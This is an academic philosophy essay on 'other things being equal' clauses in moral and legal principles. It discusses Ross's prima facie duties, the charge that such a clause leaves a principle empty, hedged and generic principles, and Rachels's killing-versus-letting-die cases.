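# "Other things being equal" in moral and legal principles, and why the clause is hard to apply when the stakes are catastrophic

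## What an "other things being equal" clause says

"Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal". Speakers add the phrase to a general claim to show that it holds only if nothing else relevant interferes or differs. Cicero used it in an everyday sense, and economists later made it a technical term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), William Petty was probably the first to use it in print in English, in 1662. He argued that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn would cost twice as much silver as before, "caeteris paribus".

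Moral and legal principles carry an "other things being equal" clause, usually unstated, which means that a principle settles what to do only if nothing else relevant interferes or differs. "Keep your promises", "do not withdraw from the treaty" and "do not release the product until it is safe" all sound unconditional, yet few people who accept them would follow them whatever the consequences. Most people apply such clauses every day without trouble, but doing so gets much harder when a mistake would be catastrophic and the facts are unclear. Philosophers have worked out what the clause means mainly by studying small cases, especially promises.

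*Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (Pietroski 1993) gives one such case. Morty has promised to meet a friend at the station by 3:00. On the way he sees a badly injured child in an alley, and if he stops to help he will be late. Morty ought to keep his promise, and he ought to help the child. Two further assumptions look harmless. One is that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and the other is that a person can do whatever he ought to do. Together with Morty's two obligations, these assumptions imply that he can help the child and still be at the station by 3:00, which is false.

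Morty should help the child, and hardly anyone would doubt it. The puzzle is how to describe the situation without contradiction, and the obvious place to look for the error is the promise rule. Read without exceptions, the rule is that anyone who promises to do something has an overall duty to do it, meaning a duty that holds once everything relevant is taken into account. Morty's case is a counterexample, so the rule, read this way, is false.

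But the promise still seems to matter. Morty ought to have been at the station on time if there had been no child in the alley. Because he made the promise, he also has something to regret afterwards and a reason to let someone know he is running late. Some true claim about promises has to account for these facts.

### Ross's answer

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, had given the standard account of that truth. His account falls between two simpler theories. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises, allow no exceptions for the sake of duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, so a promise matters only through its results.

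Ross objects to Moore with an example in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and all other consequences are of equal value. Moore's theory implies that one ought to break the promise. Ross thinks almost nobody believes this, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking it. A defender of Moore can reply that the other consequences are never equal, since every broken promise weakens the general trust on which promising depends. Ross answers by increasing the good on the other side until it slightly exceeds the loss of trust as well. The theory then still requires breaking the promise for a trivial gain, which seems just as implausible. Ross also gives the case of two men dying alone together, where a broken promise could not affect anyone's trust, and doubts that the duty would vanish.

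So promises carry weight of their own but can be outweighed. Ross introduced the idea of a "prima facie duty" to describe this. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Whether it is one's actual duty depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Besides the duty to keep promises, Ross lists duties to make up for wrongs one has done, repay services one has received, see that happiness is fairly distributed, do good to others, improve oneself and, as a separate and stricter duty, avoid harming others.

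Ross apologised for the name "prima facie", which means "at first sight" and so suggests an appearance that closer inspection might dispel. But for Ross, the promise is an objective feature of the situation, as real after the child turns up as before. Frederick (2014), in *Moral Laws, Laws of Nature and Dispositions*, complains that Ross sometimes used the phrase for duties that are only apparent. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", Latin for "to that extent". A pro tanto duty counts in favour of an act but, unlike an overall duty, does not settle the matter.

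Ross explains how pro tanto duties relate to overall duty by comparing them to physical forces. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. For example, gravity always pulls a refrigerator magnet towards the floor, and the law of gravity still holds when a stronger magnetic force keeps the magnet in place. In the same way, a promise always tends to make an act right, and the general principle can hold without exception if it is about tendencies rather than overall duty.

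Ross himself points out the main limit of the comparison, which is that gravity causes motion but a promise does not cause the rightness of keeping it. He likens the link between the promise and that rightness to the link between the properties of a geometrical figure. Pietroski raises another difficulty. Equal pushes north and east send a ball north-east, but Morty should not divide his energies and spend half of them on getting to the station. Pietroski replies that theories of forces need not all combine forces by averaging them. We can imagine a world in which a push north simply beats a push east, and morality may work more like that. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that we cannot use the analogy to work out how strong each duty is or how duties combine.

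This distinction removes the contradiction. Morty has a pro tanto duty to be at the station and another to help the child, but his overall duty is to help the child. The assumption that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both holds only for overall duties. Pro tanto duties are like the tendencies of a ball pushed from north and south, which tends to go each way but has no tendency to go both ways at once. Pietroski then uses the clause to connect the two kinds of duty, saying that a person has a pro tanto duty to do something if and only if, other things being equal, he ought overall to do it.

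### Three readings of the clause

That formula is ambiguous because "other things being equal" has at least three meanings. The table states the promise principle under each meaning.

| Reading | What the clause amounts to | "Keep your promises" becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative | Of two options alike in every other respect, prefer this one | If two acts differ only in that one keeps a promise and the other breaks it, do the one that keeps it |
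| No-defeater | Unless something defeats this | Whoever has promised to do something ought overall to do it, unless some fact defeats the promise |
| Normality | In normal circumstances | In normal circumstances, whoever has promised to do something ought overall to do it |

A defeater, in the middle row, is a fact that stops a principle from settling what to do.

Philosophers of science make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a comparative claim is that, other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash. This requires only that the other factors stay the same. "Planets have elliptical orbits, other things being equal" requires the other forces on the planet to be absent or negligible, and holding them constant is not enough. "Birds can fly" is naturally read as a claim about normal birds. *Everything Else Being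 Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) separates "all other things being equal" from "all other things being normal" in the logic of preference, and connects the second with cases where something can defeat a preference.

The three readings are easy to confuse because they give the same result in Morty's case. His two options differ in far more than the promise, the injured child is a defeater, and finding an injured child in an alley is not normal. The clause's condition therefore fails on every reading, and the principle implies nothing about whether he should go to the station.

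They do give different results in other cases. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. The comparative principle does not apply, because the acts also differ in how much good they produce. The no-defeater principle applies, because one extra unit is too little to defeat a promise, and Ross agrees that the promise should be kept. If the two acts produced exactly equal good, the comparative principle would be enough, and Ross says he would not hesitate to keep the promise. The comparative reading is therefore the safest of the three but also the least useful, since real options almost always differ in more than one respect. Ross still uses the Latin phrase this way when he writes that, ceteris paribus, we should pay our debts rather than give the money to charity when we cannot do both.

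The normality reading and the no-defeater reading can give different answers. Suppose Morty sets out for the station during a city-wide power cut, but the streets are passable. The circumstances are not normal, but he should still go. Or suppose Morty is a paramedic who made his promise for a working day, when injured children are a normal part of his afternoon. If "normal" means "usual", the principle now implies that he ought to leave the child and catch his friend's train. One could insist that circumstances are normal only when nothing defeats the promise, but then the normality reading is the no-defeater reading under another name. Accounts of normality in the sciences also differ on what "normal" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gerhard Schurz understands normality as high objective probability, while Wolfgang Spohn ties it to what a rational person expects,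 or at least does not rule out.

For promises, most people probably have the no-defeater reading in mind. The choice of reading matters in practice because each reading requires different evidence. Applying the comparative principle requires checking that two options match. Applying the no-defeater principle requires ruling out facts that would defeat it. Applying the normality principle requires knowing what is usual, which is a poor basis for judging a situation that has never occurred before.

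### Outweighed and cancelled duties

A defeater can either outweigh a duty or cancel it, and Frederick illustrates both with one promise. Tom has promised to take Geri to the ball, but he has also promised to pick up Spike from the hospital, which discharges Spike that same evening. If the promise to Spike matters more, Tom's duty to Geri still counts but is outweighed. If Geri instead got the promise out of Tom by threats or fraud, his duty to her is cancelled and does not count at all.

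Frederick treats these as exceptions at two separate steps. Making a promise creates a duty unless something voids it, and one ought overall to act on that duty unless a conflicting duty outweighs it. Each step thus has its own other-things-equal clause, and a person who invokes "the exception" may mean an exception at either step. A later article, *Pro-Tanto Obligations and Ceteris-Paribus Rules* (2015), calls the two kinds of exception "duty-voiding" and "duty-overriding".

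Coercion is the clearest example of something that cancels a duty. Chwang argues that a coerced promise provides no additional moral reason to do what one promised. He tests this with a case in which the threat does not continue. A mugger who is about to leave for his own country for good makes his victim promise to mail him money tomorrow. The victim has nothing more to fear, so any remaining reason to pay would have to come from the promise, and Chwang holds that there is none.

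The difference affects what Tom owes Geri afterwards. If he goes to the hospital, he owes her amends, even if only an explanation, but if she tricked him into the promise, he need not apologise for staying at home. Ross observed that when we justifiably break a promise, we feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and recognise a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. Pietroski thinks that once the child is in the ambulance, Morty has a pro tanto duty to tell his friend he will be late, because the original duty never went away. Similarly, a ball pushed equally hard from opposite sides does not move, but both forces still act on it and may crush it.

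An outweighed duty can also become decisive later. If a passing doctor takes over the child's care at 2:50 and Morty can still reach the station by 3:00, he should go. Tom's promise, which was obtained by fraud, does not become binding when his evening becomes free.

It is not always obvious whether a principle has been outweighed or did not apply, since both lead to the same act. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks discusses a similar case, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a child drowning in a pond. One view is that the promise still counts in favour of the dinner but the child's need outweighs it. Another is that the principle has a built-in "unless", so that promises do not apply at all when a life is at stake. Knoks models both views formally, and both imply that one ought to save the child. He also proves that the model with weights is equivalent to a part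 of the model with built-in exceptions. So the conclusion about what to do cannot settle which view is right. What is owed afterwards is better evidence, and in Morty's case it favours outweighing, because he owes the friend on the platform a call.

### Two questions about the clause

There are two independent reasons to worry about the clause, even though so far it looks like a sensible way to fix a principle that is false without it.

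One question is whether the repaired principle has any content. "Keep your promises unless something defeats them" sounds close to "keep your promises, except when you need not". If any awkward case can count as an exception, the principle excludes nothing and is true only because it is empty. Pietroski replies that every exception must have an independent explanation. The same worry arises in law, where drafters must decide how much of an exception to write down.

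The other question is whether anyone can tell that the clause's condition is met. A principle might have definite content and still be of little use if nobody can find out whether a defeater is present. Ross thought the general principles of pro tanto duty were as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, but he gave no general rules for ranking them when they conflict. He described a person's conclusion about overall duty as a "considered opinion (it is never more)", partly because he thought almost any act will eventually help or harm many people in ways the person acting knows nothing about.

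In a higher-stakes example from Pietroski, Mildred flips a switch that, unknown to her or anyone else, launches a missile that will kill millions. Her ignorance may affect how much we blame her, but not whether she had a pro tanto duty to leave the switch alone. On this view, whether other things are equal is a fact about the situation, and everyone involved can be wrong about it.

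## Does the clause leave the principle empty?

Philosophers have brought the charge of emptiness against scientific laws as well as moral principles. Applied to promises, it has five steps.

1. Without an other-things-equal clause, "whoever has promised to do something ought overall to do it" is false. Morty's case is a counterexample.
2. The clause is either shorthand for a list of exceptions or a catch-all that covers any exception whatever.
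3. Nobody can write the list in advance.
4. A catch-all clause amounts to "unless not". It turns the principle into "whoever has promised to do something ought to do it, unless it is not the case that they ought to".
5. That sentence is true whatever people ought to do, so the principle has no content.

Smith's *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy* (2007) reports that many philosophers, including Stephen Schiffer, accept the choice in step 2 for scientific laws. Schiffer also worried, more radically, that a sentence with an open-ended clause may not state anything complete enough to be true or false. According to Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), Fred Feldman raised that worry about moral principles, and Jonathan Dancy raised the milder worry that the clause makes them uninformative.

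In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy describes what happens when someone tries to list every exception to a principle. A promise gives no reason to act if the promised act is immoral, so we add "and the act is not immoral". It also gives none if it was made under duress, so we add that too. Dancy sees no obvious end to these additions, except that our ingenuity may run out. Väyrynen adds that any list short enough to learn would contain only examples of exceptions, perhaps unrepresentative ones, and could easily mislead us in a new case.

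Even a single entry on a list of exceptions can need an exception of its own. Threats usually cancel the duty to keep a promise, so the list might include "unless someone extracted the promise by threats." But suppose a ruler is planning to invade a neighbouring country, and other countries use threats to make him promise that he won't. Väyrynen thinks it can be permissible to extract such a promise, and that the ruler may still have a duty to keep it. Legislators face the same difficulty when they draft exceptions to statutes.

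The fourth step is the doubtful one. Nearly everyone who accepts that killing is wrong agrees that killing an attacker in necessary self-defence is an exception and that killing someone out of curiosity is not. People make such judgements without consulting a list of exceptions, and they often agree about cases they have never met. They seem to be applying some standard, and a good answer to the charge of emptiness has to identify it.

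### An explanation for every failure

Pietroski calls the clause a "promissory note" to the effect that every exception has a correct explanation. If someone pushes a billiard ball north and it doesn't move north, the law about pushes still holds as long as something else, such as a second push, explains why. His example of an exception that was later explained is the orbit of Uranus, which did not seem to fit Newton's mechanics. Astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, looked in the right place and found Neptune.

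He puts this into a formula for laws of the form "other things being equal, whenever something is F, something is G". Here "CP" marks the clause, "∀" means "for every", "∃" means "there is", "∨" means "or" and "¬" means "not":

CP[∀x(Fx → ∃y Gy)] is true if and only if

∀x{Fx → [∃y Gy ∨ ∃H∃z(H ≠ F and the fact that Hz explains why ¬∃y Gy)]}

Whenever F holds, either G follows or some other factor, H, explains why it doesn't. For promises, F is that someone has promised to do something, and G is that they ought overall to do it. In Morty's case, H is the child's injury.

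Read this way, the principle differs from "keep your promises unless not". It would be false if someone were free to break even one promise and nothing explained why. Morty can't appeal to the clause just because he would rather not go to the station. Whatever explains the exception should also have effects elsewhere, as Neptune did. The child's injury passes this test, since it would give any passer-by a duty to help, even one who had promised nothing.

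The formula is too easy to satisfy. John Earman and John Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object to accounts of this kind with the worthless supposed law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Many spherical bodies don't, but in each case what the body is made of explains why. A rubber ball's molecular structure also explains many other things about it, so the explanation is independent in the required sense and the supposed law passes the test.

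The same thing happens in ethics with the principle "other things being equal, acts done on Tuesdays ought to be done". A woman ought not to steal a bicycle on a Tuesday, because that is theft. A man has no duty to whistle in the bath on a Tuesday, because whistling makes no difference to anybody. Whenever a Tuesday act is not a duty, something other than the day of the week explains why, so the principle comes out true. Given the link Pietroski draws between the clause and pro tanto duty, it would follow that everyone has a pro tanto duty to do every act open to them on a Tuesday, including theft.

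This objection may apply even more strongly to ethics than to science. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss Joseph Raz's view that nothing about value is arbitrary, so there is always an explanation of why a good thing is good or a bad thing bad. Many philosophers would agree. But if every moral fact has an explanation, so does every failure of a supposed moral principle, and the second half of Pietroski's formula is true whatever we substitute for F and G.

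One repair is to require that the explaining factor interfere with something. If we take the injured child out of Morty's story, he ought to go to the station. If we take the theft out of the Tuesday story, by supposing that the bicycle belongs to the woman, she is riding her own bicycle on a Tuesday, which she has no duty to do. The child's injury therefore interferes with a reason Morty already had, his promise, while the theft interferes with nothing, because the day of the week gave the woman no reason to do anything.

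It seems right that a moral principle has to pick out something relevant to what we ought to do, but Pietroski's formula doesn't ensure this. He requires F and G to be "kind predicates", terms that appear in a theory's genuine generalisations, and he could say that "done on a Tuesday" is not one. But he would then need a way to tell which moral generalisations are genuine, which is what the formula seemed to offer. It also isn't enough for a generalisation to be true without exceptions. Väyrynen's example, "if you were male and took birth control pills, you wouldn't get pregnant", is true but explains nothing, because the pills are irrelevant.

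### Hedged principles

Väyrynen starts from relevance. If the fact that an act would be a lie is a reason against it, we can ask why it is a reason. He calls whatever answers that question the "normative basis" of the reason. He then builds a reference to the basis into the principle, which he calls a "hedged" principle:

An act's being a lie is always a reason not to do it, provided that the act has the normative basis of that reason.

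The general schema is that anything with feature G has property M, provided that it also has the normative basis of G's contribution to M, which is whatever makes G contribute to M. An exception is permissible when, and because, that basis is absent. Whether the basis is present therefore explains why lying counts against some acts and not others.

The Tuesday principle fails this test. The fact that an act is done on a Tuesday isn't a reason to do it, so no property of the act can explain why it would be. The phrase "the normative basis" therefore refers to nothing, and Väyrynen holds that a hedged principle with this defect is either false or neither true nor false.

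Väyrynen's main example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and then betray them, and which is no fun unless they lie a great deal. Some people think that lying in the game isn't wrong, and that there isn't even an outweighed reason against it. Whether they are right depends on why lying is wrong elsewhere, and Väyrynen compares two simple theories of this. On the trust theory, lying is wrong when and because it helps undermine a beneficial social practice, such as taking other people at their word. On the entitlement theory, it is wrong when and because the speaker owes the listener the truth.

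Both theories can allow lies in the game Diplomacy, but for different reasons. The trust theory allows them if they have no significant effect on trust outside the game. The entitlement theory allows them if the players knew that the game involves lying and agreed to play. If we change the details of the game, the theories can give different answers about whether a lie is allowed.

| Case | Trust theory: a reason not to lie? | Entitlement theory: a reason not to lie? |
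| --- | --- | --- |
| Friends who know the game play it, and trust each other as much as before | No | No |
| Friends who know the game play it so often that they stop believing each other about money and work | Yes, and a stronger one the more the damage spreads | No, since they agreed to it |
| A newcomer joins without knowing that players lie, and the lies affect nobody's trust outside the game | No | Yes, since she agreed to nothing of the kind |
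| A government death squad agent asks where an activist is hiding | No, since a practice that gave him a claim to the truth would not be beneficial | No, since he has no right to the information |

Two people can therefore both accept the principle "lying is wrong" and disagree about the newcomer. They can also say what they disagree about, which would be impossible if the principle meant "lying is wrong unless it isn't". The example also shows that the hedged principle achieves little without a theory of the basis. Väyrynen concedes that on their own such principles make "only a thin and limited contribution" to explaining moral facts.

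A sceptic may reply that the hedged principle is still empty, because "Lying counts against an act provided that whatever makes lying count is present" sounds close to a tautology. Väyrynen answers that the basis has to explain the reason. The property of being a lie that we have a reason not to tell accompanies every such reason but doesn't explain any of them, so it can't be the basis. The hedged principle also implies that the same property explains the reason in every case, which could be false.

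That commitment is open to attack, because there might be two kinds of promise. One is binding because it is irrational to drop one's own commitments for no good reason, and the other because the person who received the promise has a right to what was promised. Väyrynen replies that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis. This saves the account, but if principles often had to be split this way, a person would need a great many of them.

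I think another of Väyrynen's concessions weakens his view more. He allows that the link between the basis and the reason may have exceptions. For example, lying may be wrong because it undermines the listener's autonomy, but someone might deserve to have his autonomy undermined. Väyrynen suggests that in many such cases we should conclude that we had picked the wrong basis. If we don't, we again have an unlisted exception, this time to the link between the basis and the reason.

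A hedged principle can be true however common its exceptions are. Earman and Roberts, by contrast, think that a generalisation with a clause can be relied on only if other things are equal in sufficiently many of its applications. Väyrynen imagines the world of the Mad Max films, where most killings are acts of necessary self-defence and so are exceptions to the principle against killing. The principle is still true there. It explains why the few murders are wrong, and the absence of the basis on which killing is wrong explains why the other killings are not. A crisis that makes exceptions common therefore doesn't remove a principle's content.

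Knoks's formal comparison of hedges with weights shows where a hedge's content can come from. In the weighted model of the dinner promise, one rule favours the dinner, another favours saving the drowning child, and a ranking gives their weights in the situation. A rule is binding if its condition is met and no conflicting rule whose condition is also met has equal or greater weight. The model with built-in exceptions has no ranking.

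One translates weights into hedges by adding to each rule's exceptions the condition of every conflicting rule that weighs at least as much. Knoks proves that the two models then agree on what one ought to do, which facts are reasons for which acts, and which reasons defeat which. In these cases the other principles and their weights determine the content of the "unless", so it is neither a list that somebody has to make up nor a catch-all.

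The ranking applies to one situation, and the model takes it as given, so it can't be used to work out how much a promise weighs against a new kind of danger. Knoks also assumes that any two conflicting rules can be compared in weight, and when they weigh the same, neither is binding. Exceptions that cancel a duty, such as coercion, don't come from a conflicting rule, and the modeller has to write them into his mixed model, which has both weights and hedges. He cautions that all the models are very simple.

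### Other ways to keep the principle

Holton, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*, reads the clause as "that's it", meaning that the facts already mentioned are all the relevant ones. The principle against killing becomes "an act is wrong if it is a killing and that's it". To conclude that a particular killing was wrong, one has to add the premise "that's it". If the victim turns out to have been about to murder someone, that premise was false, but the principle is still true. The proposal usefully shows exactly which claim a person applying the principle has to defend. But that claim covers everything relevant to the case, and it is hard to establish without already knowing what can be relevant.

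Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare moral principles with the sentence "fish eggs turn into fish". Most fish eggs never do, since other animals eat them or pollution kills them, but the sentence is still true and informative about fish eggs. On their view it holds in "privileged conditions", and "lying is wrong" is true in the same way. On this account, lies in the board game Diplomacy are innocent because the players agreed to the game in privileged conditions, where lying does count against an act.

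Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, argues that "privileged conditions" can mean two things and that neither saves the principle from emptiness. The phrase may mean conditions that reveal the nature of lying. In a laboratory, a biologist can protect fish eggs from predators and poison and watch them hatch. But every lie involves a liar, a motive, a listener and consequences, so lying cannot be isolated in the same way. The phrase may also mean the conditions in which lying is wrong. The principle then amounts to "lying is wrong when it is wrong", which is as empty as the original charge claimed.

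Lance and Little answer that a person who understands matches knows when to strike one, and that someone who understands lying likewise knows when it is wrong. Tsu objects that this skill doesn't fix which conditions count as privileged, because a person could strike matches just as successfully while calling wet conditions privileged and dry ones exceptional. I think this shows that practical skill alone is not enough. Väyrynen's account could fill the gap, since it would make conditions privileged for lying exactly when the basis of the reason against lying is present.

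In *Moral Principles as Generics*, Thakral compares moral principles to generic statements. "Tigers are striped" is a generic because it is general without specifying how many tigers have to be striped. Generics follow no simple rule about numbers. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. Moral principles seem to behave similarly. "Stealing is wrong" would still be true if an overwhelming number of thefts turned out to be excusable. It also passes a standard test for generics, because people hear little difference between it and "stealing is usually wrong".

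Thakral concludes that moral principles explain verdicts and help children to learn right from wrong, but lend little support to a verdict on a particular act. Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, but it would be a mistake to infer that the mosquito on your arm does. He argues that even the belief that a particular frog jumps rests on our background knowledge of how common jumping is among frogs of its kind, rather than on the generic "frogs jump". He accepts that committed Kantians will not hear moral principles this way. On his view the clause has content, since generics can be false, but the principle is almost useless to someone in a situation unlike any before.

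In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, Henry Richardson (1990) proposes changing the principle when we meet a hard case. We make the norm more specific by adding clauses about who should do what, when, how and to whom, and we defend the new version by showing how well it fits with our other commitments. Morty might replace "keep your appointments" with "keep your appointments unless doing so means leaving an injured person without help". This describes well how professions revise their codes, but it doesn't complete the list of exceptions. The more specific norm will meet its own hard cases, and a person in an emergency has to specify the norm during the emergency.

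### Doing without principles

Dancy draws a more radical conclusion from the failure of lists. His view, particularism, is that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable stock of principles. Particularism rests on the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In an example from Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism* (2006), the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

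Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. His ethical examples include someone who promises not to keep his next three promises, and wiping a torturer's brow, which is considerate but not made any better by that. If he is right, Ross's list of pro tanto duties fails as well, because even a promise doesn't always count in favour of keeping it. Shelly Kagan calls a related mistake about how factors combine the "additive fallacy".

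Dancy also uses holism to explain the growing list of conditions. If I promise to do something, my promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is what he calls an "enabling condition". Without it the promise would not be a reason, but it is not a further reason to act. Adding every such condition to the principle produces a guarantee that a reason is present, which is different from the reason itself, and Dancy sees no need for that guarantee.

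Holism doesn't establish particularism, however. Cullity, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*, points out that particularism about reasons and particularism about principles are logically independent, and that some philosophers hold one and reject the other. Väyrynen makes use of this independence. On a hedged principle, the fact that I promised can be a reason today and no reason tomorrow, depending on whether the basis for that reason is present. The principle therefore implies the variation that Dancy points to.

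Philosophers still disagree about whether people would judge worse without principles. Dancy thinks experience can guide judgment instead. A person who has seen tact matter in one case learns to look out for it, without inferring that it must matter in the next. He compares this with knowing the word "and", whose uses go well beyond joining two statements and share no common core. A common worry about judging without principles is special pleading, in which someone agrees that an act would be wrong for others but finds that his own case is different. A principle that he accepted beforehand at least gives other people something to hold him to. This advantage is modest in small matters, such as a friend being late for dinner, and grows when the person who decides that a case is exceptional also gains from the decision.

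### What the normality reading implies

Smith, who gives the fullest version of the normality reading, answers the charge by rejecting step 2. Both options in that step, the list and the catch-all, treat the clause as an extra condition in the "if" part of the principle. Smith thinks the clause changes the kind of "if" instead.

His example is "If it had not rained today, we would have gone to the cricket." This is false if, unknown to the speaker, the trains had also broken down. With "other things being equal" added, the sentence can still be true, because it is more normal for trains to run than to stand still. The clause changes which dry days the sentence is about, from those most similar to today to those that are most normal.

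"If A, then other things being equal B" is true if the most normal situations where A and B both hold are more normal than the most normal ones where A holds without B. "Whoever has promised to do something ought, other things being equal, to do it" is therefore true if promises bind in the most normal cases of promising. It would be false if they normally did not bind, so it isn't empty. Smith adds that someone who thinks all such statements are trivially true must suppose there is no ranking of situations by normality. In that case, "if I drop this glass, other things being equal it will break" and "if I drop this glass, other things being equal it will not break" would both be true.

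Smith's account depends on what "normal" means, but he says little about this. He doubts that it means "frequent" or "functioning as designed". He suggests that the most normal situations are those in which the tendencies that explain most about our world operate without exception. Our own world, which contains broken trains and injured children, therefore need not be among the most normal ones.

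From "if you promised, then other things being equal you ought to do it" and "you promised", it doesn't follow that you ought to do it. The argument also needs the premise that your situation is sufficiently normal. Usually this premise is true and obvious, so nobody notices that it's missing.

On the normality reading, the premise that conditions are normal is false in a war, an epidemic or a reactor accident. The principle may still be true, but it implies nothing about what to do, because it concerns only the most normal cases. An exception to the duty to keep promises would permit breaking a promise, whereas under abnormal conditions the principle neither permits breaking it nor requires keeping it. People who argue that an emergency has suspended a rule often treat the absence of an instruction as a permission, but that step needs a separate argument.

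Smith's account allows us to write principles for abnormal conditions in advance. Most peacocks are blue and most albino peacocks are white, and the second generalisation holds even though albino peacocks are already exceptions to the first. In the same way, "if there is an epidemic, then other things being equal doctors ought to keep their promises to patients" is true if doctors ought to keep those promises in the most normal epidemics. But it doesn't follow from the general principle about promises, so it needs separate support. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, nobody has much idea what the most normal one would be like.

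Logicians have tried to close this gap with rules for extending a principle to special conditions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, uses an example from John Horty about table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus you ought to eat it with your fingers. A sensible guest concludes that the napkin rule still applies to asparagus but the rule about fingers doesn't. Parent argues that obligations would fail as "cues for action" if we could never extend them to more specific conditions. His system extends each obligation by default unless a more specific one conflicts with it.

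Parent also ranks situations separately by how good and how normal they are, so an exception can be abnormal without being bad. With a ranking by goodness alone, the two rules about fingers would absurdly imply that you ought not to be served asparagus.

If we reason about a catastrophe in this way, an ordinary promise stays in force until we find a specific obligation that overrides it. This policy is workable and gives an answer where the normality reading alone gives none. But it is a policy for drawing conclusions, and someone can accept the principle and reject the policy. It also depends on someone having already worked out the more specific obligations, as etiquette writers have done for asparagus.

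### Content without guidance

Väyrynen is fairly optimistic about how people manage with principles they only partly understand. A person may be sure that censorship is wrong without knowing exactly why, or what to think about pornography or Holocaust denial. She may still know that the reason against censorship covers open discussion of public policy and academic freedom, and this is enough to make her judgements reliable within a certain range. Thinking about more cases can widen the range. This seems a fair description of ordinary moral competence, but it also shows that the competence comes from familiar cases. Väyrynen claims only that it may extend to some new ones.

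Suppose a doctor has promised to keep a patient's diagnosis secret, and the patient turns out to have the first known case of a disease. If the disease spreads by touch, the danger to his family and neighbours outweighs the promise. If it doesn't spread at all, she should keep the promise, because breaking it could lose him his job without protecting anyone. The doctor understands the principle and knows which fact her duty depends on, but establishing that fact may take weeks of laboratory work, and she has to decide today whether to telephone his wife.

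## Comparing two cases that differ in one respect

The doctor with the secret diagnosis faces many facts at once and cannot change them one at a time to see which ones matter. Philosophers can do this by inventing two cases that differ in only one respect and asking whether that difference changes our verdict. This method relies on the comparative reading of the clause, since the description of the cases makes other things equal.

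### Smith and Jones

The best-known example is in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). In 1973 the American Medical Association had adopted a statement that condemned "mercy killing" but let patients and their families decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. People often defend this distinction by arguing that killing is worse than letting die. To test whether killing is worse in itself, Rachels argues, we need two cases that are exactly alike except that one involves killing and the other letting die. Otherwise some other difference might explain our verdicts.

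Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks in with the same plan. As he enters, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches the boy drown, ready to push his head back under, but he doesn't need to.

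Rachels thinks we would not want to say that Jones behaved better than Smith. The two men had the same motive and aim. If Jones pleaded that he only let the child die, the plea would have no weight.

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaved no better than Smith.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in this pair.
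4. If it makes no difference in this pair, it makes none in itself, and so none in any other pair.
5. So a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

Rachels accepts that most actual killings are much worse than most actual cases of letting die, but he attributes this to other factors, such as the greed of murderers and the compassion of doctors who stop treatment. Comparing actual cases would therefore mislead us about killing in itself. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he called his conclusion the "Equivalence Thesis".

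The conclusion has consequences well beyond hospitals. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, points out that if the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral significance, ordinary morality is badly wrong in one of two ways. Either we may kill to protect our personal projects, much as we now let strangers die while we pursue those projects, or we must sacrifice far more than we do to help people in need.

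### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that step 4 assumes that each moral factor contributes a separate positive or negative amount and that the sum determines the status of the act. On this assumption, killing contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, so a single pair of cases is enough to measure it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than by, say, multiplication. He also points out that in other pairs of cases, killing seems far worse than letting die. If Rachels's inference from his pair is valid, so is the same inference from one of these, and together they would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die.

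Woollard describes such a pair. You work for a mountain rescue service and are driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for treatment that will save their lives. On the way you see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. You could free him, but the delay would kill both your passengers, so you drive on. In the second version, the boulder blocks the road, and you can get through only by pushing it onto Charlie. In both versions you must choose between Charlie's life and the lives of your passengers. Woollard thinks it is clearly permissible to drive past Charlie and clearly impermissible to push the boulder.

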